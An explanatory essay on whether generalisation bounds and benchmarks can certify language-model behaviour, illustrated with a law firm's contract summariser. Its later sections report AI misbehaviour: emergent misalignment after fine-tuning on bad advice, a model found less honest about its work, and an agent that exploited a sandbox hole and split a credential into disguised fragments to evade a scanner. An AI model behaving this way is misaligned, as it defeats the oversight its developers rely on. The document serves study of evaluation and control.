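However, the bound covers a *smoothed* version of the model. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the proof mixes the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. This guess gets a weight of about C/(1 + C), which is one tenth in the compute-optimal illustration. The mixing hardly affects the average loss, but if the smoothed model wrote a 300-token summary, about 30 of the tokens would be random. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about two would be. Nobody would deploy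 either smoothed model. The unsmoothed models are presumably better, but the theorem does not cover them.

Finzi and colleagues' main claim is that larger compute-optimal models provably generalise better. As these models grow, the ratio N/D stays the same, while the variation in the loss and the quantisation gap both fall. Those two terms contribute only 0.13 of the 1.8 in the illustration, so most of any large improvement would have to come from needing fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues argue that larger models do need fewer, because the information a model learns from its training text grows more slowly than its parameter count. They test the theory on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data.

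### Bounds for the unmodified model

Bazinet and colleagues avoid changing the model at all. They train a second, much simpler model, the *surrogate*, for which a good bound is available, and then measure how often the two disagree. Whenever the original model gets a case wrong, either the surrogate gets it wrong too or the two give different answers. So

error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement

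Checking for disagreement doesn't require knowing the right answers, so unlabelled data will do.

An image classifier had a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10. A compressed surrogate of about 30 bytes gave an error bound of 35%, and a PAC-Bayes surrogate gave 28%. The tightest bound, 17%, came from training the surrogate on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest. Because this bound relies on a held-out test, the surrogate's complexity doesn't enter it.

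The language-model experiments use DistilBERT and GPT-2, both small by current standards, fine-tuned to label Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The main results use the Huber loss, which here ranges from 0 to 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss, 0.010, but a bound of 0.152. The surrogate for GPT-2 had also learned from the unlabelled reviews, so its description enters the bound twice, once for the surrogate's own error and once for its disagreement with GPT-2.

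Bazinet and colleagues call both bounds non-vacuous because both are below the maximum loss of 0.18. But answering each review by coin toss, with complete confidence, would score 0 half the time and 0.18 the other half, for an average loss of 0.09. The GPT-2 bound is higher than that, so it doesn't rule out performance worse than a coin toss. Bazinet and colleagues also report bounds on the plain error rate, which are below 50% for both models and therefore show that both do better than a coin toss on that measure.

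A two-way classifier is also much simpler than a program that writes text. The language-model experiment in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses such a classifier too, fine-tuning a classification layer on top of a language model to sort tweets into hate speech and other tweets. Bazinet and colleagues suggest that token-level bounds might extend their own method to text generation, but leave this to future work.

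*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) bounds next-token prediction on new passages of 32 tokens. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. The size penalty in the bound depends on how many dictionary features the model ever uses, rather than on its parameter count. The table below converts the paper's results, from 70,000 test passages, into the average probability assigned to the actual next token. The measured figures are for a version of each model that runs on the rewritten internal state, and all predictions are mixed half and half with a uniform guess.

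| Model | Guessing | Guaranteed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 165 |
| Gemma-2B | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 86 |

The GPT-2 bound is non-vacuous, but the guaranteed probability is less than twice what guessing gives. The bound also depends on having enough data to find the features in use. It became vacuous when this step used 32,000 tokens instead of 200,000.

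Much of the looseness comes from a crude count. GPT-2 used 24,399 of the 24,576 features in the dictionary, and the bound's formula for the number of ways to choose them produces a penalty of about 7 bits per token. An exact count, equivalent to counting the ways to leave out 177 features, would reduce the penalty to about 1.4 bits. But with nearly the whole dictionary in use, it is hard to see how the small number of features could explain much about why the model generalises.

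The theorem also treats the language model as fixed before anyone draws the test passages. Hoeffding's inequality applies directly in that case, with no penalty for the model's size. For GPT-2 and 70,000 passages, it would give a margin of less than 0.1 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this direct calculation is tighter, and say they want to explain generalisation in terms of the model's internal structure.

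### A bound for post-training

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) provides a bound for the kind of post-training that teaches a model to solve problems, which none of the results above covers. In this kind of training, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and an algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests.

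A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. To handle this, the proof draws all the random numbers in advance. With those numbers fixed, each answer is an ordinary function of the prompt and the model, and the compression argument applies. Let m be the number of training prompts, n the number of answers sampled for each, and C the length in bits of the change that training made to the model. For a score between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

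true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

The bound does not restrict how the developer finds the change, so Zhu and colleagues can train in two stages. They first train a "teacher" in the usual way, by adding an *adapter*, a set of extra trainable numbers, to the frozen model Qwen3.5-4B. They then train a "student" to imitate the teacher. The student starts from the same frozen model but has only 3,984 trainable numbers, and they round each of these to one of five values after training. Encoding the whole change takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. They also count 4 bits for choosing the best of ten rounding schemes.

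The student keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. Its guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the original Qwen model. This bound is the most useful of the group because beating the original model is a much more demanding standard than beating a random guess, and it shows that training improved performance on unseen prompts from the same source as the training data.

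The guarantee doesn't cover the teacher, the more accurate model and the one a company would prefer to sell. Even the smallest standard adapter on the 4-billion-parameter model gave a vacuous bound. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the smallest adapter's guaranteed accuracy was slightly better than random guessing but below what that model achieved with no training. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody has shown that such extreme compression works for the much larger models in commercial use.

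The theorem also assumes that the prompts are independent draws. The database task has 2,544,390 questions about only 16,583 databases, an average of about 153 questions each. The guarantee is sound for further questions about the same databases. For a database that the model has never seen, a more cautious count would treat each database as one example, which would raise the compression penalty from 3 points to roughly 41.

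The guarantee also requires that the base model did not learn from the sampled prompts. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, and some of the question collections had been public for years, so its pretraining text may have included them. A held-out test drawn from the same collections would have the same problem.

### The bound against a held-out test

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training prompts, samples so many answers to each that √(1/n) is negligible, and accepts a δ of 0.05. If training made a change that she can describe in 100 bits, the penalty is

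√( (100 × 0.693 + 2 × 4.61 + 3.69) / 20,000 ) = √( 82.2 / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.064

A training accuracy of 80% would then guarantee a true accuracy of about 73.6%. But a hundred bits is very little, roughly what a text file uses to store a twelve-letter word. The next table gives the penalty for larger changes and the margin for a test on 10,000 fresh prompts.

| Basis of the guarantee | Description length | Penalty in percentage points |
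|---|---|---|
| Tiny change, 10,000 training prompts | 100 bits | 6.4 |
| The student's mathematics adapter, 10,000 training prompts | 7,726 bits | 52 |
| Adapter with 80,000 numbers of 16 bits, 10,000 training prompts | 1,280,000 bits | 666 |
| Any model, 10,000 held-out prompts | no charge | 1.2 |

The bound is useless even for a modest adapter with 80,000 numbers. With 10,000 prompts, the penalty reaches 100 points at about 29,000 bits, which is only enough to store 1,800 16-bit numbers.

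The held-out figure is again the Hoeffding margin, which is the same for a 100-bit change as for a model with a trillion parameters. Zhu and colleagues prove nearly the same result in an appendix. They show that for a separate set of prompts with checkable answers, possibly from a different distribution, the bound needs no compression term as long as nobody used those prompts to choose the model. Their margin is 1.4 points instead of 1.2 because it also allows for randomness in the model's answers. They use the bound to measure how a student trained in one area does in another. The mathematics student improved on the base model in all three other areas, while the database student did about 4 points worse than the base model at mathematics.

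Zhu and colleagues used far more than 10,000 prompts in their main experiment, which is why the penalties were only 6 to 11 points. For mathematics, the penalty comes to about 11 points with 456,285 prompts. A held-out test would need only about 125 prompts to give an equally narrow margin. To save computation, they estimated the student's training accuracy from a random sample of 4,096 prompts. If they had kept that many prompts out of training and scored the student on those, the margin would have been about 2 points, without compressing anything.

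A bound computed from the training data has one practical advantage, which is that the developer can train on all her data. This should help most when data are scarce, but that is also when the penalty is large. If the law firm fine-tuned a model on its 1,000 contracts, even a 100-bit change would carry a penalty of 20 points. Holding back 200 contracts for testing would give a margin of less than 9 points, but would leave only 800 for training.

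### Explaining generalisation

Defenders of these bounds can reply that the comparison misses the point, because the bounds are meant to explain why models generalise, while a held-out test shows only that a model does well on new cases. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal defend their looser bound in this way, and Finzi and colleagues describe their aim as high-level understanding. As an explanation, a bound can be valuable even if it is looser than a test, and it may not matter much that it applies to a related, compressed model instead of the deployed one.

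The reply works best for the post-training result. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model skills that carry over to new problems or fits it too closely to its training examples. The mathematics student's change takes up 7,726 bits, less than one fiftieth of a bit for each of the 456,285 training problems, so it can't have stored the answers. Whatever the student gained from training must fit in a kilobyte and still be general enough to help with a large share of the problems. A test score alone could not show this. The result doesn't settle what the teacher learned, since the teacher's much larger adapter has room for both general skills and memorised answers.

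Zhu and colleagues also want to certify products, which the reply doesn't cover. They propose "verified specialization", in which an organisation trains an open model on its own data and obtains a lower bound on the model's expected accuracy before using it. The law firm is the sort of customer they have in mind. But their method needs a program that can check each answer, and nobody has one for contract summaries. If the firm's lawyers checked the answers instead, they would learn more from 200 contracts kept out of training than from a bound computed on the other 800.

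## What would even a tight bound leave out?

Suppose theorists proved a perfect bound, under which the model's expected loss on new text from its training distribution exactly equals its loss on the training text. The partner at the law firm would then know how well the model predicts new text of the kind it learned from, on average. She still wouldn't know how it handles other kinds of documents, such as ship charters, whether predicting text well makes its summaries accurate, or what happens when someone drafts a contract to mislead it. A held-out test from the same distribution has the same gaps, but a tester can collect ship charters and test the model on them, whereas a bound computed from the training data covers only the distribution those data came from.

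### From leases to ship charters

Theorists have extended the bounds to cover a change of distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution, the *source*, will do well on another, the *target*. Their answer has three terms:

error on the target ≤ error on the source + discrepancy + joint error

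Two functions in the hypothesis class may give different answers more often on one distribution than on the other. The *discrepancy* is the largest difference between the source and target disagreement rates for any pair in the class. The *joint error* is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single function in the class achieves.

The short proof compares the trained model with that best function, h*. On the target, the model's error rate is at most that of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus the discrepancy. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the three terms.

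Anyone with labelled source data can measure the source error, and unlabelled documents are enough to estimate the discrepancy. The joint error is harder to estimate because it depends on the right answers for the target, which the user lacks. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it nonestimable and warns that it can ruin the guarantee even when the discrepancy is zero. For example, if leases in two countries use identical wording but a clause is binding in one country and void in the other, no summariser that sees only the text can be right about that clause in both.

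For neural networks, the discrepancy is usually the worse problem. According to *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017), the bound relies on the "incapacity" of the functions in the class to detect a difference between source and target. A network able to summarise contracts can easily tell a lease from a ship charter, so its class will contain pairs of functions that agree on leases and disagree on charters. Such pairs raise the discrepancy, so the bound guarantees less as the class becomes more capable. Developers can lower the discrepancy by training a network to discard whatever information separates the two kinds of document, but *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that this may raise the joint error. In the example of the two countries, the discarded information would include which country's law applies.

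Breitholtz (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, computed the existing bounds for image classifiers and found all of them vacuous. Much of the looseness came from the usual allowance for sample size, which got worse when combined with the measures of shift. PAC-Bayes methods tightened the bounds considerably. The tightest bound that could be estimated gave more weight to source examples that are common in the target, which works only if the source and target distributions overlap.

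### A red pixel and the colour grue

Aaronson and colleagues describe a case in which the discrepancy is as large as possible, yet nobody would expect the network to fail. The network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo. Then someone shows it a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow.

Two rules fit the training photos equally well. The first answers "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs. The second does the same when the pixel is red but swaps the answers when it is yellow. A network can represent the second rule nearly as easily as the first. The rules agree on every training photo and disagree on every photo with a yellow pixel, so changing one pixel is enough to make the discrepancy 1 and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues vacuous. The classical theory doesn't favour the first rule either.

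Nelson Goodman's puzzle, the source of the earlier word "saferous", has the same structure. Something is *grue* if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. Every emerald anyone has examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. Goodman argued that "green" is not inherently simpler than "grue", even though the definition of "grue" mentions a date. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until that date, then green) would find "green" contrived, because they could define it only by mentioning a date.

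Aaronson and colleagues respond by assuming that the world comes to a learner already divided into features, and by preferring rules that use few of them. In their version of the puzzle there are two features, the time and whether the stone is an emerald. "Green" uses one of these and "grue" uses both, so a learner restricted to one feature can't learn "grue". Their theorem generalises the idea. Let the true rule depend on at most k of n features, and let d be the VC dimension of the class of rules on any k features. For some constant C, suppose the number of training examples m satisfies

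m ≥ C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that uses at most k features and fits all the examples has an error of at most ε. This holds on the training distribution and on any other distribution that matches it on every feature that the true rule or the learned rule uses. Searching for the right features adds little to the number of examples needed, since a thousand times as many candidates adds only about 7 to the logarithm.

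An exact match is a strong requirement, so a second version allows partial overlap. Any event involving the relevant features that has a probability of at least ε in use must have had at least r times that probability in training, for some fixed r above zero. The number of examples needed then grows by a factor of at least 1/r.

The theorem doesn't cover the rule that swaps its answers, because that rule uses the pixel and the pixel has changed. The theorem can therefore reassure only people who know which features their model uses, and nobody can list those for a large language model. Even with such a list, ship charters would fail the overlap condition, because terms such as "laytime" (the time allowed for loading a ship) and "demurrage" (the charge for exceeding that time) matter to a correct summary of a charter and may never occur in a lease.

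Goodman's objection also still partly applies. The first layer of a neural network mixes its inputs, so the features the network works with may not be the ones a person would name. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that holds under any rotation of the features. But treating "grue" as a basic feature is not a rotation, and for someone who did so, "green" would still be the rule that needs two features. The theorem depends on a division into features, which is an assumption about the world that has to come from outside the theorem.

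In their experiment, they trained simple classifiers on census data from Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then applied them to Texans. A penalty on complexity controlled how many of the 711 data columns each classifier used.

| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| about 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| about 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
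| about 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| about 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test it, because it compares the two states one feature at a time, while the theorem concerns the features jointly. Still, someone choosing between the first and last classifiers on held-out Californian data would have chosen the last, which scored a tenth of a point higher, and lost more than nine points in Texas.

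### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, varying only the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

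On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, two copies typically gave different answers for 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

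These models are now old, and even then a larger classifier with far more pretraining did better, averaging 55.5% on the pixelated pictures. But its copies still varied about nine times as much on those pictures as on the ordinary test. The problem also occurred without artificial damage. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a system for detecting eye disease from retinal photographs. They found two whose confidence was almost equally well calibrated for the four types of camera used in training, but whose calibration differed markedly for a fifth.

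This differs from the better-known failure in which the training data mislead every model in the same way. One system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots, and any model trained to do well on those pictures would have learned to use them. When a procedure is underspecified, what the model learns depends partly on chance. If the law firm's vendor retrained its summariser with a new seed, the new version might match the old one on leases but do better or worse on charters, and nobody could tell which by testing it on leases.

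Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that language models need more than statistical generalisation for a similar reason. The loss is averaged over text that occurs, so it doesn't measure what a model does with text that never occurs. They demonstrated this with a toy language in which every sentence is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". Its two rules are that the numbers must match and that no a may follow a b. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding "bb".

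They trained three groups of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One group trained only on correct sentences. The other two also trained on prompts that broke the second rule, with completions that broke the first rule in one group and obeyed it in the other.

| Extra training | Loss on held-out sentences | Broken prompts completed with matching numbers |
|---|---|---|
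| None | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Completions with unequal numbers | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Completions with equal numbers | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are nearly the same, but the behaviour is very different. Even without extra training, the result ranged from 34% to 63% depending on the seed.

Real text is messier than this language, and almost any prompt may have some small chance of appearing on the web. Reizinger and colleagues address this case with a proof about *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They take a model that provably has this ability on an artificial distribution and construct a second model that swaps the first one's two most probable answers after long prompts containing such examples. The swap adds at most about 0.7 to the loss on a passage where it happens. If one passage in a million contained such a prompt, the average loss would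 rise by less than a millionth. The tightest pretraining bound above allowed a gap of 0.18, which is far too large to distinguish the two models.

The proof shows that such a model exists, not that training would find it. The 43.7% is encouraging evidence that something in the network or the training algorithm favoured the sensible continuation, because a model choosing at random would almost never get the numbers to match. Reizinger and colleagues want theorists to study these tendencies, since the loss can't reveal them.

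### What the loss measures

Low loss on ordinary text doesn't make a model truthful either. Over many passages, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose nine in ten writers finish a certain sentence with the same mistake and the rest finish it correctly. The best possible predictor gives the mistake a probability of 90%, for an average loss of 0.33. A model that instead gave the correct ending 90% would have an average loss of about 2.1, so pretraining would push it towards the mistake.

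The loss also gives every token equal weight. If a lease says the tenant may not sublet and a summary leaves out "not", the error is one token in perhaps 300, though it may be the only token the client cares about.

Post-training uses a score closer to what people want, and a bound limits how far the expected score can fall. For arithmetic, or for code with thorough tests, a good score is nearly the same as a good answer. But raters may approve a fluent contract summary that omits a clause they also missed, and even a perfect bound would guarantee only that they keep approving such summaries. The score may also have no bearing on whether the model will keep a client's secrets.

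### Trained on bad car advice

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* show how much a model's behaviour can change in areas the training score doesn't measure. Betley and co-workers reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model's answers to questions unrelated to programming included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

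Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on one field at a time. They asked each model 44 unrelated questions and had another model grade the replies for malice or for promoting illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment. For example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on the corresponding sets of right answers did not produce broad misalignment.

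A generalisation bound for that training run would cover only further questions about cars, so even a perfectly tight one would not rule out the bank robbery.

Rates of misaligned answers vary a good deal between studies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports between 17% and 35% across its models and subjects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning and misaligned ones more than 40% of the time after it. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), which mixed ordinary chat into the training data, only one of six models showed a significant effect, at 18%. These figures aren't directly comparable. Domingues and colleagues warn that a rate depends on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They still found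 the effect when they used one procedure for eight models and thirteen sets of training data, but found almost none in models trained on good answers to the same prompts. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, from text by and about all sorts of people, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the sort of character who would give it. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal state before and after fine-tuning, and found a feature they call a "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original model's internal state produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them, which is evidence that the feature helps cause the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits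 a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying such a structure before the harmful fine-tuning.

On this explanation, the bad car advice fits two patterns, as the emeralds did. The model could learn to give bad advice about cars, or to be someone who gives bad advice. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) tried several learning schedules on one narrow task, looking for runs that fitted the training data equally well but did less damage elsewhere. They found no strong examples, which suggests that training reaches the broad pattern more easily than the narrow one.

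The explanation isn't settled. Domingues and colleagues describe rival accounts, based on either the intent that the data imply or the training process itself, and note that each rests on different models and data. It is also unclear how lasting the change is. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with just 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports a quick recovery at first, but attributes it largely to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly switch the same model between misaligned and aligned.

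Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than absurd ones in these experiments, which is a concern for anyone whose training data contain plausible mistakes. But the law firm has somewhat less reason to worry than the experiments suggest, because most of them used answers that a model had written to be wrong. With data written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only where fine-tuning had left the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

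### Inputs that depend on the model

The discussion so far assumes that nobody chooses the new documents based on how the model reads them, but an opponent's lawyer might. Suppose the firm's model gets 99.99% of contracts right, and the lawyer can run the same model on 10,000 random variations of a draft. If each variation has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of failure, she has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the model gets wrong, which she can then send to the firm. The guarantee about the average still holds, but it applies to contracts drawn at random, not to one selected because the model gets it wrong.

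Under the overlap condition of Aaronson and colleagues, if she sends only contracts from the failing one in 10,000, then r is at most 1/10,000, and the theorem requires at least 10,000 times as many training examples. If nothing like her contract could have appeared in training, r is zero and no number of examples is enough. Checking every possible document isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 documents of just 1,000 tokens.

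Even without an opponent, a model's output can affect its later inputs. When a model writes a summary, it predicts each new word from text that includes its own earlier words, but the token-level bounds apply to predicting the next word after text from the training data. Scoring whole answers, as Zhu and colleagues did for post-training, avoids this problem. An *agent*, a model that takes actions such as moving files or sending messages, also changes what it will read later. If it files a contract in the wrong client's folder, it may use the wrong documents in later steps.

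If such an agent makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 under normal conditions, and its mistakes are independent, it will average 0.1 mistakes over a 100-step task. But if the first mistake puts it in a situation so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong, the average is nearly 5. Real agents sometimes notice and undo a mistake, so the true average probably lies in between, but the error rate per step isn't enough to determine where.

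A developer could draw whole tasks at random and score each as one example. The examples would then be independent again, provided that no task affects the next. That condition fails if, for example, an agent edits the firm's standard lease in one task and so changes the contracts it will read in later ones.

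## What evidence is used instead?

When developers release a large language model, they publish test scores and descriptions of its behaviour rather than a generalisation bound. This practice predates language models and began with shared datasets on which researchers competed for the best score on held-out data. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems dates the first such benchmarks to the late 1950s. They were little used through the 1970s and became popular in the late 1980s, as pattern recognition turned into machine learning.

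People who disagree about why a method works can use a benchmark to agree on whether it beats another. In the 2010s, companies competed fiercely on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark that included telling breeds of spaniel apart. Hardt writes that chief executives now tell shareholders their model's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions.

The methods that won on ImageNet mostly won elsewhere too, even though researchers used the same public test sets for years to choose between models. By one website's count, more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone. A statistician would have expected this reuse to make the results unreliable. The union bound can allow for a large number of models if researchers fix them all in advance, but they designed new models after seeing which earlier ones had scored well. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that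 made machine learning" and thinks the field got away with neglecting the methodology mostly by luck.

The case for trusting benchmarks was itself based on their track record. Researchers built much of that record with image classifiers, whose training data they knew. Hardt points out that testers neither know nor control what data a language model has been trained on.

### The scores that developers choose to show

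*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, by Stefan Baack, Christo Buschek and Maty Bohacek, also examines how often developers use the same benchmarks in their launch announcements. Of the 231 benchmarks counted, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (39%) in only one release. The most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the announcements, the tenth most popular in 25% and the fifteenth in 16%. A customer comparing models from two companies may therefore find few scores that both companies report.

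Developers also disagree about what a given benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks it had created itself.

Criticism of a benchmark doesn't seem to stop developers from citing it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark of very hard questions, had answers that conflicted with peer-reviewed research. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the announcements came after that report. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks currently serve less as standard measurements than as material for a story of progress.

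This evidence is about how developers advertise their models. Baack and colleagues left out the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, and developers also run tests that they never publicise. Still, the announcements would give the partner at the law firm little help, because about 7% of the questions in the five most popular benchmarks of general knowledge concern law, and answering an exam question is a different task from summarising a lease.

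### What each kind of test is meant to show

When a model solves the tasks in a capability benchmark, that is evidence that it can solve similar ones. Safety testers often need evidence that a model can't do something. They give it tasks such as breaking into a computer system and hope that it fails, because failure would suggest that it can't help an attacker much. But failure is weaker evidence than success, since the model might have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

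Developers use test results to decide which precautions a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI may then deploy it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A test can measure how many systems the model broke into, but someone still has to decide how much risk reduction is sufficient.

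In *red-teaming*, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One success refutes a claim that the model never misbehaves in that way. If the testers find nothing, the developer can infer that the failure is hard to find for people with similar skill, time and access. The law firm could red-team its summariser by paying a lawyer to write misleading contracts. OpenAI now uses models for some of this work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape the closed environment in which it trains new ones.

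Other safety evaluations measure what a model tends to do when nobody is provoking it. Testers give it realistic tasks and count how often it lies about its work or goes beyond its instructions. The count is easiest to interpret when compared with an earlier model's. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after such a comparison. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to press on without permission. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The cancellation is decent evidence that these tests influence decisions, at least when a model does worse than its predecessor,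 but weaker evidence of how well a model must do to be released.

### Checking the developer

This evidence is more convincing if someone other than the seller collects it. Outside evaluators may run the same kinds of test as the developer, but their results also help show whether the developer tested competently and reported honestly. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study of the model already on sale, GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, Astra carried out cyberattacks without being asked to significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

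In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- No model has attempted it during internal use.
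- If a model did plan it, the reasoning would be detectable.

The other claims depend most on the last one. If a model could plan subversion without being detected, clean results on the second and third claims would be much weaker evidence.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Outsiders who see only what the company decides to share can still find problems, but they are less able to rule them out.

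### Limited release and monitoring

Developers also release models in stages. If a closely monitored model behaves well with a few users, they infer that it will behave well with more. This is reasonable as long as the later users want similar things from it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company gave its staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model followed the contest's rules, which called for posting them on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up when blocked by the *sandbox*, the environment meant to keep them from reaching outside systems. This model spent an hour finding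 a hole in the sandbox and then posted the results.

On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran, so that the scanner never read it whole.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had caught none of this behaviour. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access for staff.

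OpenAI built the safeguards in response to incidents like the ones it replayed, so the result is better evidence about a repeat of those incidents than about a new kind. A test set has the same weakness once someone has used it to design the system being tested. OpenAI makes a similar point about testing in general, writing that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

Monitoring doesn't require anyone to have predicted the model's behaviour before release, but it must detect a failure early enough for someone to stop it. Relying on this may be acceptable when an agent is slowly working its way out of a sandbox, but not when a model might leak a contract, because detecting the leak afterwards is too late to prevent it.

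### From test results to "very low" risk

The place where a developer puts much of this evidence together is the *system card*, a report that accompanies a model and describes its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, covers a model with gains over its predecessor in programming, computer use and long office tasks. Anthropic argues about its risk mostly by comparison:

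1. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model already on general release.
2. Anthropic assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, roughly the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions.
3. Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties.

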